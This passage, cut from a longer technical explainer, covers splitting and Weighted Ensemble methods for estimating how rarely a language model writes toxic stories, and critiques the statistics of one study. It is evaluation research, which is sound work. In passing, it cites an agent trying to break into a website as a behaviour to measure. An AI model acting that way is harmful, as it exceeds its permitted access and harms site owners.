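3. Replace each discarded completion. Pick a survivor at random, copy it up to and including the first token at which its score exceeds $z$, and let the model write the rest.
4. Multiply the running estimate by $1 - K/N$, and repeat until the $k$-th lowest height is above the final threshold.

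At the end, the program multiplies its estimate by the fraction of current completions that show the event, since some may have crossed the final threshold and then fallen back below it. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) describes a run in which all 20 simulated paths had passed the last level but only six had reached the target, so the factor was 6/20.

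Discarding completions is safe here because they are finished and have not reached the final threshold, which every completion with the event must exceed. But if the program ranked unfinished prefixes at a checkpoint, dropped the lowest 90% and multiplied by 0.1, it would lose texts that might still have turned toxic, and the estimate would be too low on average.

This safety requires generating more tokens. In the all-"b" example, let the score of a prefix be the number of "b" tokens before the first other token. About half the completions have height zero, so the first round discards all of them, and the algorithm then advances one token per round. It reaches the 14% error in the first row of the table, but generates about 115,000 tokens instead of 20,000 because it finishes every completion before ranking it.

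In an idealised case, where heights vary continuously and every replacement is an independent draw from above the level, *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* derives a relative standard deviation close to $\sqrt{-\ln p / N}$ for large $N$. With $p = 2^{-20}$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this is 11.8%. The paper finds that replacing one particle at a time is best for both variance and computation, but this would take about 14,000 sequential rounds. Replacing the lowest 100 particles in each round takes about 130 rounds and raises the idealised error only to 12.1%. The larger batch is the better choice for a language model because it can generate many sequences in parallel.

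### When adaptive levels remain unbiased

Real runs do not meet the idealised assumptions. A replacement shares its opening with its parent, and two texts that have just crossed the same level may have different prospects. Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased anyway, for any score, any number of particles and any $k$, under these conditions:

- The process is a Markov chain, and each copy restarts from the first point strictly above the level, using the chain's own transition probabilities.
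- The choice of level uses only what the particles did up to the point where they crossed it. The $k$-th lowest height qualifies, since checking whether it is at most $z$ requires knowing only which completions ever exceed $z$. The average height does not qualify, because it depends on how far the best completions go beyond $z$.
- The program chooses the number of copies from the same information, and divides each particle's weight by its expected number of copies.
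- The run ends with probability one. In addition, either the number of rounds has a fixed bound or the weights of all particles, including discarded ones, always sum to one.

A language model with a length limit can satisfy all of them. It has finitely many possible prefixes, so the score takes finitely many values. Since the level rises in every round, the number of rounds is bounded.

The practical difficulty is ties. In continuous time, two paths almost never have the same height. In discrete time, the program may copy a survivor up to the token where it reached its height, and if the copy's new ending never scores higher, the two are tied. Ties are also very common when a classifier rates texts from 1 to 10.

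The algorithm above handles ties by discarding every particle at or below the level, even if this is more than $k$ particles. For example, with $k = 1$ and four completions of heights 2, 5, 5 and 9, the first round discards the 2 and contributes a factor of 3/4. If the replacement has height 7, the next level is 5. The second round discards both completions at 5 and contributes a factor of 2/4, so the running estimate is 3/8. If all the particles are tied below the final threshold, none survive and the estimate is zero.

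Bréhier and colleagues tested the effect of mishandling ties. They estimated the probability that a random walk with a downward drift reaches an upper barrier before a lower one, which was $3.60 \times 10^{-4}$. The correct algorithm gave this value with 10 to 200 particles. A version that always discarded exactly one particle, even when several were tied, gave $1.74 \times 10^{-4}$ with 100 particles. A second version also allowed restarts from points exactly at the level and gave $3.26 \times 10^{-4}$. When the true value was $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$, the first version's estimate was too low by a factor of almost 100.

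These errors disappear as the simulation's time step shrinks, because ties become rare. Text generation can't use this fix because it has no step smaller than a token. Bréhier and colleagues also describe a variant that redraws the crossing step until the new value exceeds the level. This prevents ties if two draws almost never have the same score. But two copies of a prefix can easily draw the same token, so for text the variant would reduce ties without removing them.

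### Shared ancestry and skewed errors

Each round of copying replaces some particles with copies of others. In the all-"b" example with a checkpoint every four tokens, only about 20 of the 1,000 original particles have descendants among the final hits. With 100 particles, about two would. Bréhier and colleagues show a run in which all 20 final paths descend from two ancestors.

This does no harm in the all-"b" example, where the survivors are identical anyway, but it matters when the early part of a text affects the outcome. Suppose 0.2% of stories begin with an unusual opening, and every story passes each of the first three checkpoints with probability 1/16, whatever its opening. After the third checkpoint, a story with the unusual opening is certain to turn toxic, while any other story turns toxic with probability 0.002. The two kinds of opening contribute almost equally to $p$, which is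 again about $10^{-6}$.

A run with 1,000 particles starts with about two unusual openings. They have no advantage at the first three checkpoints, each of which removes about 15 of every 16 particles, and in about 94% of runs none of their descendants remain after the third. These runs estimate only the probability of the ordinary route, which is about half of $p$. In the other 6% of runs, at least one descendant survives, often with several copies, and the estimate averages about nine times $p$. The mean over all runs is correct, but someone who repeats the run ten times has a better than even chance of seeing only low estimates. Because those estimates agree with each other, the person couldn't tell from them that anything is missing.

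Bréhier and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated particle that can travel from one region to another by an upper or a lower route, with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-11}$. They made six million runs with 100 particles each. With horizontal position as the score, 99% of the runs that gave a non-zero estimate found only the lower route, and their estimates averaged $1.8 \times 10^{-11}$. Another 0.04% found only the upper route and averaged $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Leaving out the 1,000 largest of the six million estimates reduced the overall mean from $6.5 \times 10^{-11}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{-11}$. With distance from the starting region as the score, the runs divided about evenly between the routes, and leaving out the 1,000 largest estimates reduced the mean only from $6.2 \times 10^{-11}$ to $4.8 \times 10^{-11}$. The literature on splitting calls this "apparent bias", meaning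 that the method is unbiased but its estimates may look biased over any practical number of runs.

Some skew remains even with a perfect score. The estimate is a product of many noisy factors, so its logarithm is roughly normal and its median lies below its mean. Bréhier and colleagues give the limiting distribution of $\hat p / p$ when the score equals $\psi$ and one particle is replaced at a time. It is log-normal with median $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma^2 = -\ln p / N$. For $p = 2^{-20}$, this approximation puts the median at 93% of the true value with 100 particles and 50% with ten.

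## Which score should define the levels, and does log-probability work?

The estimate from splitting is unbiased with any score, so a poor score only raises the variance, but it can raise it enough to cancel the method's whole advantage. Log-probability looks like the natural choice for a language model because the model computes it for every token anyway. However, "log-probability levels" can refer to any of three quantities:

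- $\ln P(x_{1:t})$, the log-probability of the text so far;
- $\ln P(v^* \mid x_{1:t})$, the log-probability that the model gives a target token or phrase $v^*$ as the continuation;
- $\ln \hat\psi_t(x_{1:t})$, the log of an estimate of the prefix value function.

The first score is poor for almost every event. The second works shortly before the target appears, and the third is as good as the estimate.

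### The ideal score

The ideal score is $\psi$, the probability that a prefix leads to the event. All particles that have just crossed a level of $\psi$ have about the same chance of reaching the event, so it hardly matters which of them the program copies. Lagnoux and Lezaud call it far from optimal to place levels directly on the measured quantity, such as the size of an overflow. They prefer boundaries on which every state has the same chance of reaching the target. If a share $\alpha$ of all paths reaches the first such boundary, the chance from there is $p/\alpha$.

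Any increasing function of $\psi$ works equally well, because adaptive splitting uses the score only to rank particles. Ranking by $\psi$, $\ln\psi$ or the log-odds $\ln\frac{\psi}{1-\psi}$ discards and copies the same particles.

The scale does matter when someone fixes the levels in advance. Suppose that $\psi$ changes in small steps, so that it cannot jump past a level. A text that starts at $\psi = c_1$ then either reaches $c_2$ exactly or ends without the event at $\psi = 0$. Since $\psi$ stays level on average, the probability $r$ of reaching $c_2$ satisfies $r\,c_2 = c_1$, so

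$$P(\text{reach } c_2 \mid \text{now at } c_1) = \frac{c_1}{c_2} = e^{-(\ln c_2 - \ln c_1)}.$$

The conditional probability of each step depends only on the distance between its two levels in $\ln\psi$, so spacing the levels equally in $\ln\psi$ makes every step equally likely. For $p = 10^{-6}$, levels at $10^{-5}, 10^{-4}, \dots, 1$ give six steps of probability 0.1. Levels at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would be useless, because the first step would have probability $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

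Tokens make $\psi$ jump, so the steps are uneven. In the example of 20 tokens that must all be "b", each "b" doubles $\psi$. The first tenfold level takes four tokens and has probability 1/16, while the second takes three more and has probability 1/8. The probabilities of the six steps still multiply to $2^{-20}$.

Bréhier and Lelièvre report that, in continuous time and with many particles, $\psi$ gives the smallest possible variance, the idealised $-p^2 \ln p / N$ from before. With any other score, the variance is at most $2p(1-p)/N$, twice that of direct Monte Carlo with $N$ samples. They regard this bound as a sign of robustness, since the variance of importance sampling has no such limit when its distribution is badly chosen. But the comparison with direct Monte Carlo is per particle, and at $p = 10^{-6}$ adaptive splitting may generate up to about 14 replacement endings for each original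 particle. In the worst case, it could therefore need about 30 times as much generation as direct sampling for the same accuracy.

At fixed checkpoints, even $\psi$ does not fully determine how many copies a prefix should get. The Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues sorts prefixes into groups, or bins, and each checkpoint contributes a sum over bins to the variance:

$$\sum_b \frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,(U_b + V_b).$$

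Here $\pi_b$ is the probability that a prefix falls in bin $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the share of particles assigned to it. $V_b$ is the variance of $\psi$ within the bin, and $U_b$ is the average variance that generation up to the next checkpoint will add. The sum is smallest when $\alpha_b$ is proportional to $\pi_b\sqrt{U_b + V_b}$. Binning by $\psi$ makes $V_b$ small, but prefixes with the same $\psi$ can differ in $U_b$. If the next 20 tokens will settle the outcome for some of these prefixes, while the outcome for the rest stays uncertain until near the end, the first group should get most of the copies for now.

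### The log-probability of the text so far

The log-probability of a text is a sum of one non-positive term per token, so it falls as the text gets longer, whatever its content. Suppose the model's entropy, the average of $-\ln P$ over its next token, is 2 nats per token. An ordinary completion of 100 tokens then has log-probability near $-200$ and probability near $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$.

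Each such text is extremely improbable, but there are roughly $e^{200}$ of them. Together they have almost all the probability, so the model is nearly certain to write one.

A fixed level of total log-probability mostly measures length. Suppose each token's log-probability has a mean of $-2$ and a standard deviation of 2, and is independent of the others. An ordinary text then passes $-100$ at about token 50, and more than 99.9% of texts have passed it by token 80. If the target is unusually probable text instead, the score starts at zero and can only fall. Every completion therefore has a maximum score of zero, so all the particles are tied and adaptive splitting stops at once.

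Thresholds must therefore depend on length. Dividing by the number of tokens is a common correction, but it leaves short texts with noisier averages. In the toy model, an average of $-3$ per token is 1.6 standard deviations below normal at token 10 and 5 at token 100. A better correction subtracts what the model itself expected:

$$M_t = -\ln P(x_{1:t}) - \sum_{s=1}^{t} H(X_s \mid x_{1:s-1}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution. The program can compute $H$ exactly, since it has the whole distribution at every step. $M_t$ is a martingale that starts at zero and rises when the model draws tokens less probable than it expected on average.

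Even the corrected score measures only how surprising a text is. In the all-"b" example, every string of 20 tokens has probability $2^{-20}$, so $M_t$ is zero for every prefix and does not distinguish a run of "b"s from any other prefix. In ordinary prose, a misspelling or an unusual name raises $M_t$ without bringing the story any closer to toxicity. Selecting for high scores makes some events harder to find. If the event is that the model gets stuck repeating a sentence, the repeated tokens are usually very predictable, and a search for surprising text would discard them.

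Log-probability is an appropriate score when the event is itself an extreme log-probability. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) study how often a small story-writing model produces completions with very low or very high probability. Here, log-probability both defines the event and measures how close a finished completion is to it. If completions differ in length, however, an unusually high log-probability may only mean that the story was short.

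Even for this event, the thresholds for unfinished text must change with position. In the toy model, suppose the event is a 100-token text with log-probability below $-300$, which is 100 nats, or five standard deviations, below the mean. Its probability is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ under a normal approximation. At token 50, a prefix has a 1% chance of reaching the event if it is already about 67 nats below the mean for its length. At token 90, it must be about 85 nats below the mean to have the same chance, and a prefix only 67 nats below has a chance of about one in ten million.

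### The log-probability of a target token

Some events consist of producing a particular token. The natural score is then the log-probability that the model gives this token, or its logit margin. Logits are the raw numbers that the model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. Parulekar and Liu, whose event is that a given token has the highest logit after a random input, use the margin between the target's logit and the highest other logit:

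$$s = z_{v^*} - \max_{v \ne v^*} z_v = \ln P(v^*) - \max_{v \ne v^*} \ln P(v).$$

The two forms are equal because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every logit. The margin suits this event better than $\ln P(v^*)$ alone because the event begins exactly at $s = 0$, whereas a token with probability 0.1 may or may not be the most likely one. Parulekar and Liu set their levels from the particles' margins and stop when the level reaches zero.

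For sampled text, the log-probability is the better form of the score. If the event is that the next token is $v^*$, then $\psi = P(v^* \mid x_{1:t})$ and the score is $\ln\psi$. Its value differs after almost every prefix, so ties are uncommon, and we can still use it to rank two prefixes when the target's probability is $10^{-9}$ after one and $10^{-8}$ after the other.

Further from the target, the score may contain no useful information. In the earlier example, $v^*$ follows half the time after a phrase that occurs in one completion in 500,000. Suppose the phrase has four tokens and $v^*$ has a probability near $10^{-9}$ everywhere else. As the model writes the phrase, $\psi$ climbs from $10^{-6}$ to about 0.5, but the score stays near $-20.7$ for the first three tokens and jumps to $-0.7$ at the fourth. Before the jump, the program would rank prefixes by whether $v^*$ has probability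 $10^{-9}$ or $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which has nothing to do with the phrase. Copying prefixes on that basis makes the phrase no more likely and reduces the variety of texts that might lead to it.

For a target of several tokens, the score can instead be the number of target tokens already written, but some levels may be much harder to reach than others. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the three-token target "the", "was", "and" has probability $2.59 \times 10^{-3}$, whereas "the", "was", "connect" has probability $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$. So at most about one in 2,000 of the texts that match the first two tokens also match "connect". Splitting can sum over that last token instead of simulating it.

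An event such as toxicity has no single target token. One can add the probabilities of a list of words, but the sum misses insults that use none of them. It also rises for harmless sentences in which a listed word would be a natural continuation.

### The log of an estimated ψ

The third meaning has the right target, but $\psi$ is unknown. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) notes that people usually choose the score from intuition or rough knowledge of how the event happens. For text, one can instead learn an approximation to $\psi$. Zhao and colleagues train twist functions for targets defined only by a potential, which is a value assigned to the finished text. They describe the twists as estimating the expected future value of the potential at each token. If the potential is 1 for completions with the event and 0 for the rest, this expected value is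 $\psi$.

Their training method draws on density ratio estimation, which learns how much more common something is in one collection of samples than in another. By Bayes' rule, a prefix is $\psi/p$ times as common among texts with the event as among all texts. Learning this ratio therefore gives $\psi$ up to the unknown constant factor $p$, which does not affect the ranking. But training needs texts with the event, and at $p = 10^{-6}$ finding each one takes a million ordinary completions on average.

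How accurate must the estimate be? Suppose that splitting keeps prefixes with probability $q$ at some checkpoint, and that $\ln\psi$ among the survivors varies with standard deviation $\sigma$ in a way the score does not detect. If $\psi$ is roughly log-normal and the program draws its $N$ copies at random, this checkpoint adds a relative variance of

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{e^{\sigma^2}}{q} - 1\right).$$

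With $q = 0.1$ and $N = 1{,}000$, a perfect score gives 0.009, or an error of 9.5% from this checkpoint. If $\sigma = 1$, the learned score is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7 and the error is 16%. If $\sigma = 2$, the score is typically wrong by a factor of 7.4 and the error is 74%. A learned score that is wrong by a factor of two or three is therefore still useful, but one that is often wrong by a factor of ten may not be.

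Errors are probably largest early in the text, when most of what determines the outcome has yet to be written. Early errors also do more damage, because discarding a prefix at token 10 discards all its possible continuations. As the earlier example of stories with an unusual opening showed, this can produce estimates that agree with each other but are all too low.

Overestimating $\psi$ for every early prefix is harmless at a fixed checkpoint, since the ranking stays the same, but it causes a different problem in adaptive splitting, which scores a completion by the highest score that any of its prefixes reaches. Suppose that the true $\psi$ at token 20 is $10^{-5}$ and the estimate is $10^{-3}$, while later estimates are correct. To exceed the score at token 20, a completion must then raise the true $\psi$ a hundredfold, which only about one in a hundred does. Many completions therefore have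 their highest score at that same token, and the next level becomes a step of probability 0.01.

Estimating $\psi$ from 64 continuations per prefix fails far from the event but could still help at the last level or two. The estimate's relative standard deviation is 38% at $\psi = 0.1$ and 124% at $\psi = 0.01$. The model's internal vectors provide information with less computation, and Liu and colleagues use them for their bins with no additional training. Binning only requires prefixes in the same bin to have similar chances of reaching the event, so there is no need to know which bin is nearer to it.

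### Thresholds that change with position

When the event depends on the finished text, the same classifier score can mean different things at different positions. Bréhier and Lelièvre give an exact formula for Brownian motion, where the event is that the path is above $a$ at time $T$:

$$\psi(t, x) = 1 - F\!\left(\frac{a - x}{\sqrt{T - t}}\right),$$

with $F$ the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. What matters is the distance to the threshold relative to how far the path can still move. Below the threshold, the same position becomes less promising as time runs out. Above it, the same position becomes safer.

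They also propose a score that requires no knowledge of the process. When the path is at or below $a$, the score is $x - a$, which is zero or negative. When the path is above $a$, the score is $t/T$, the share of time that has passed. The first levels bring paths above the threshold, and the later levels select paths that are above it at later and later times. The threshold $a$ can also rise with time, so that the requirement is lower at early positions.

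Bréhier and Lelièvre tested this score on a process that is pulled back towards zero. They estimated the probability of an event, $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$, using 10,000 runs of 100 particles each. With the position itself as the score, 57% of the runs returned zero because no path was still above the threshold at the end, and the relative standard deviation was about 161%. With the new score, no run returned zero, but the relative standard deviation only fell to about 134%. The theoretical optimum, for a score equal to $\psi$, is about 36%.

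For a toxicity classifier, the first levels would require the text to reach the toxicity threshold at some token, and later levels would require it to be above the threshold closer and closer to the end. This handles a story in which a character makes a threat and then apologises, but it does not help with one that looks harmless until its last sentence.

### Setting the levels during a run

Ranking the particles, as in the worked case of subset simulation, sets every level except the last, which is the event itself. In the power-grid study by Liu and colleagues, the score is a stability margin that becomes negative when the grid fails. When the threshold for the worst 10% of samples reaches zero, the algorithm stops adding levels and counts the share of samples that have failed. The study's average estimate of $4.89 \times 10^{-4}$ corresponds to three steps of 0.1 and a final share of 0.489.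 *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses the same stopping rule for its RARETRAP method, which scores prompt-response pairs by the severity of the response.

A survival share of 0.1 is conventional, but a larger share can be more efficient. With 1,000 particles, a share of 0.1 reaches $p = 10^{-6}$ in six levels and 5,500 evaluations, with an error of 23%. A share of 0.5 needs 20 levels and about 10,500 evaluations, but its error is 14%. It could match the 23% error with 370 particles and about 3,900 evaluations. These figures assume that the program replaces only the discarded particles and that the samples are independent. The larger share takes longer to run in parallel, because 20 rounds must run one after another instead of six. For text, it also keeps more of the original openings in each round.

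Ranking also makes the scale of the score irrelevant, which is useful with classifiers. The *Iterative Unalignment* paper defines one of its events as a profanity classifier's probability exceeding a cutoff, which is set as high as 0.999. Fixed levels at equal distances below 0.999 would be badly placed, because most of the relevant differences are close to 1. In log-odds, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are about evenly spaced, at 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. If the program stores numbers at low precision, it should rank by log-odds. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds to 1 and texts with very different log-odds become tied.

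Coarse scores cause ties that no change of scale can remove. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 stories from 1 to 10, and 970 of them get a 1. The program is set to keep 100, but the 100th-highest rating is 1. By the earlier rule for ties, it must discard all 970 and record a factor of 0.03. If the judge is a language model, the program can average the ten ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each. This gives fractional scores, which break most of the ties.

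If the step between two neighbouring ratings is very improbable, all the particles may fail to make it. This is called extinction, and it makes the estimate zero. With 1,000 independent particles, the probability of extinction is 37% for a step with probability 0.001 and about 0.004% for a step with probability 0.01. The average over repeated runs must include the zeros. Leaving them out would make it about 58% too high for the 0.001 step. Using more particles reduces the risk of extinction, and so does using a finer score if the finer differences are related to $\psi$.

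### Events with only a yes or no

Many events have no graded score. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) argues that most unwanted behaviours are either present or absent, such as an agent trying to break into a website or a response containing a slur. With only this label, every completion without the event scores zero, so the only available level is the event itself and splitting reduces to direct Monte Carlo.

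The yes-or-no label applies to the finished text. The probability $\psi$ of a yes varies from prefix to prefix, so intermediate levels exist in principle, but the label does not reveal them. Defining them requires a substitute score, such as a classifier's probability or a judge's rating. Xun and colleagues point out that such a score needs careful design for each behaviour. Their comparison therefore omits Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, which trains twist functions on samples with progressively higher classifier scores.

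A substitute score also takes computation. With 1,000 particles and nine intermediate checkpoints, a program must compute 9,000 scores before it has any finished text to label. If a large language model must read the prefix for each score, scoring may take more computation than generation. Dorman and colleagues suggest steering the sampling with a quantity that is easier to compute and correlates with the one of interest, although their own experiments use the same quantity for both purposes.

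The main risk is that the substitute score misses some of the ways the event can happen, so the estimate leaves out part of $p$, as it does with any level that the event can bypass. Suppose that one completion in 100,000 reaches the highest level of the substitute score and 5% of these show the event. The estimate is then $5 \times 10^{-7}$. If low-scoring texts that show the event contribute another $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the true value is $10^{-6}$, and adding particles will not correct the error. Weighted Ensemble keeps some low-scoring prefixes, so its estimate remains correct on average. But it keeps only a few, so most runs would still come out too low and a few much too high.

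Some events have natural milestones that avoid this error. An agent cannot break into a website without first sending it a request, so "has sent a request" is a valid level for the break-in. This level helps only if requests are uncommon. If the agent contacts websites in nearly every task, almost all particles pass the level and the improbable step still has to happen.

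## What have experiments with branching prefixes found?

The most direct test of branching on prefixes is the Weighted Ensemble study by Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026. Their method adapts a 1996 technique for simulating how proteins meet and bind. It copies and drops unfinished texts, as splitting does, but sorts them into bins instead of cutting them off at levels. To match the accuracy of direct Monte Carlo on short toxic stories, the best version needed about half as many completions, while some versions needed several times as many.

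### Weights and bins

Every particle carries a weight, which is the share of the model's total probability that it represents. With $N$ particles, each starts at $1/N$. The program then repeats three steps until the texts are finished:

1. **Propagation.** The model continues each prefix to the next checkpoint with ordinary random draws. The weights stay the same.
2. **Binning.** The program sorts the prefixes into bins and adds up the weight $W_b$ in each bin $b$.
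3. **Resampling.** The program gives bin $b$ a number of places $n_b$. It fills them by drawing from the prefixes in that bin, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and gives each copy the weight $W_b/n_b$.

The estimate is the total weight of the completions that show the event.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 prefixes fall in a bin for unusual openings, the other 990 fall in a bin for ordinary ones, and each bin gets 500 places. The program copies each unusual prefix about 50 times and drops about half of the ordinary ones. Each copy of an unusual prefix then has a weight of 0.00002, and each remaining ordinary prefix has a weight of 0.00198. If one of the 500 unusual copies leads to a toxic completion and no ordinary prefix does, the estimated probability of a toxic completion is $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The smallest nonzero estimate from direct sampling with 1,000 completions is $10^{-3}$.

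Splitting by levels discards everything below a level, so the event must be impossible to reach without passing that level. Bins avoid this restriction because resampling leaves each bin's total weight unchanged. They also need no order, so a story can score high, then low, then high again, and the program moves it from bin to bin. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any bins, as long as the program chooses them using only the information available so far. The disadvantage is that bins with little chance of producing the event keep using up particles. Liu and colleagues gave every occupied bin about the same number, whatever its chance of producing the event.

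### How bins affect the error

For large $N$, the variance of the estimate is about $\sigma^2/N$, where

$$\sigma^2 = U_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \sum_b \frac{\pi_{k,b}^2}{\alpha_{k,b}}\,\big(U_{k,b} + V_{k,b}\big).$$

The inner sum is one checkpoint's contribution, as given earlier, where $\pi_{k,b}$ is the probability of bin $b$ and $\alpha_{k,b}$ is its share of the particles. Among texts in bin $b$ at checkpoint $k$, the variance of the prefix value function $\psi$ at the next checkpoint is $U_{k,b} + V_{k,b}$. The propagation term $U_{k,b}$ comes from the next stretch of text, and the within-bin term $V_{k,b}$ comes from differences in $\psi$ inside the bin. $U_0$ comes from the tokens before the first checkpoint, so no choice of bins can reduce it.

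In the example with two bins, the number of completions needed depends heavily on how the prefixes are sorted. Suppose there is one checkpoint and the unusual 1% of prefixes each have a $10^{-3}$ chance of turning toxic, while the others have none. Then $p = 10^{-5}$. With half the particles in each bin, $\sigma^2$ is about $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $10^{-5}$ for direct Monte Carlo, so direct sampling needs 48 times as many completions. If the small bin instead holds a random 1% of the prefixes, $\sigma^2$ rises to almost $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and the method needs twice as many completions as direct sampling.

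Adding bins does not always help. When each bin gets an equal share, doubling the number of bins reduces a checkpoint's contribution only if the sum of $\pi_{k,b}^2(U_{k,b}+V_{k,b})$ falls by more than half.

(The formula assumes fixed bins, whereas the study builds some of its bins from the particles themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore treat it as an approximation for their own runs.)

### Clusters early, the event score later

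The obvious way to sort prefixes is by the score that defines the event, here the output of a toxicity classifier. Liu and colleagues set eleven boundaries based on the scores of the current prefixes, the first at the median, the second at the top quarter, the third at the top eighth, and so on. They also add some fixed boundaries at high scores.

With 14,336 particles and only the eleven boundaries, the top bin at the first checkpoint contains seven prefixes, and the program makes about 170 copies of each. The bottom bin is reduced from 7,168 prefixes to about 1,195, each with a weight of $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$. If a text from the bottom bin turns toxic later, its descendants can add roughly that much to the estimate, which is 34 times the true probability for one of the prompts below. Early scores therefore harm the estimate when they are uninformative, and after four tokens a classifier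 has little text to judge.

For the early checkpoints, the study also tries grouping prefixes by the model's internal vectors. One version averages the last-layer vectors over all generated tokens, scales the result to length one and reduces it to 32 dimensions. It then sorts the prefixes into 12 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. The clustering doesn't use toxicity labels, so it helps only if toxic stories tend to start in the smaller clusters, or at least in clusters whose prefixes have similar chances of becoming toxic. At a later checkpoint, the program switches to bins based on the event score.

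One of the paper's examples follows a story about a stubborn donkey, with a toxicity threshold of 7. The story scored $-1.19$ at token 4, $-4.13$ at token 8, $0.68$ at token 12 and $6.33$ at token 16. Its two continuations ended above the threshold, at 9.29 and 8.28. Two versions of a story about a mouse had higher scores at token 12, 1.36 and 1.02, but the one that survived to the end finished at 1.53. Ranking the stories by score at token 12 would therefore still have favoured the mouse story.

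In the ending classified as toxic, the donkey wants to put his head out of a hole and kick it. The classifier gives this a very high score, but few parents would object to it. The method estimates how often the classifier rates an ending as toxic, which may differ from how often people would.

### Results on toxic stories

The main experiment uses TinyStories-33M, the small story-writing model, and the prompt about the girl and the huge cabinet. Each continuation is 20 tokens long, with a checkpoint after every fourth token. A reference run of 1,048,576 direct samples gave an estimated probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 particles, and Liu and colleagues report repeating every version with 40 random seeds.

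They report a gain for each version, which is the number of direct samples needed divided by the number of particles needed for the same accuracy. They calculate it as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N s^2},$$

with $p$ from the reference run and $s$ the standard deviation between runs. The first row below is what theory predicts for direct Monte Carlo with 14,336 completions.

| Bins | Mean estimate ($\times 10^{-5}$) | Standard deviation between runs ($\times 10^{-5}$) | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
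|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct Monte Carlo, predicted) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Event score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token; then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Layers 3 and 4, latest token; then score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4, average over tokens; then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Random bins did worse than no bins, as the variance formula predicts. Fewer than one run in ten gave a non-zero estimate, and those estimates averaged about 20 times the reference value.

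Using the event score alone almost eliminated estimates of zero but still gave a larger variance than direct sampling. In these runs, 97.3% of the final completions were toxic, but most of the toxic completions were copies with tiny weights, and an occasional one with a large weight dominated the estimate. The number of rare outputs a rare-event method produces is therefore a poor measure of how well it works.

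Using clusters first and the score later reduced the variance to about half that of direct sampling, a modest improvement. A single run with the best bins has a standard deviation of 161% of the true value, compared with 237% for direct sampling. An error of 10% would require about 3.7 million particles, instead of 8.1 million completions with direct sampling. The share of zero estimates fell much more, from 84% to 3%, but this overstates the improvement because a typical non-zero estimate is still too low. If the estimates are roughly log-normal, their median is about half of their mean.

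The gain of 2.16 also doesn't include the computation used by the classifier. The best version scores each particle at tokens 12 and 16 as well as at the end, so it makes three classifier calls per completion where direct sampling makes one. If each call takes as much computation as generating the 20 tokens, each particle takes twice as much computation as a direct sample, and the gain falls to about 1.1.

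The selected versions with clusters also had gains above 1 on the other three prompts. Random bins had gains between 0.15 and 0.33 on all four prompts, and the event score alone had gains below 1 on two of them.

### How much the numbers can support

Liu and colleagues rank the versions mainly by relative error, the distance between the mean estimate and the reference. The best two versions in the table have relative errors of 4.2% and 1.0%, compared with 49.7% for the event score, but these differences mean much less than they appear to.

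The reference value comes from 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576, so its standard error is about 28%, and the average for the best bins has a standard error of the same size. Even an unbiased method with this spread would therefore often miss the reference by 30 or 40%, and agreement within 1% is luck. The average for the event score has a standard error of about 66%, so its 49.7% is not evidence of bias either. The proof of unbiasedness covers every version, including random bins, and the versions differ in the spread between their runs.

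Another example is a prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest, where the event score alone came within 0.6% of the reference, closer than either trained method, although its gain was below 1.

Selecting the best result adds to the problem. Liu and colleagues tried 16 kinds of internal representation with three choices of when, or whether, to switch to the score, giving up to 48 combinations per prompt. With this much noise, some combination will come very close to the reference by chance. The average over all tokens in the last layer is a safer choice than the single best result because it did reasonably well on all four prompts.

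The gains are also uncertain. The percentages of zeros for Weighted Ensemble on this prompt are all multiples of 1/34, so there were probably 34 runs instead of 40. A variance estimated from 34 runs is uncertain by about 25% even if the estimates are normally distributed, and by much more if they are as skewed as these. One missed run with a very high estimate could reduce a gain of 2 to below 1. At least one of the reported effective sample sizes, which are supposed to count the independent hits behind an estimate, is wrong. The value for random bins is 4,085, but they produced about 14 hits per run, and the formula's result can't exceed the number of hits.

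The study also uses the finished descendants of each prefix to estimate how much each checkpoint contributes to the variance. Clusters gave lower estimates than the event score at most checkpoints, which is consistent with the gains. Random bins gave exactly zero at every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues attribute the zeros to the bins not separating prefixes by how likely they are to reach the event. They warn against reading the zeros as low variance, since these runs produced almost no hits. The estimates could be too low for any version whose runs miss part of the event, so they are weaker evidence than the spread between runs.

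### Steering the model instead

Weighted Ensemble leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged, whereas the older approach changes them to make the event common and corrects the estimate with importance weights. Zhao and colleagues took the older approach in 2024 with twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend a population of particles step by step, weight them and resample. Splitting is a special case in which a particle gets a weight of 1 above the level and 0 below it.

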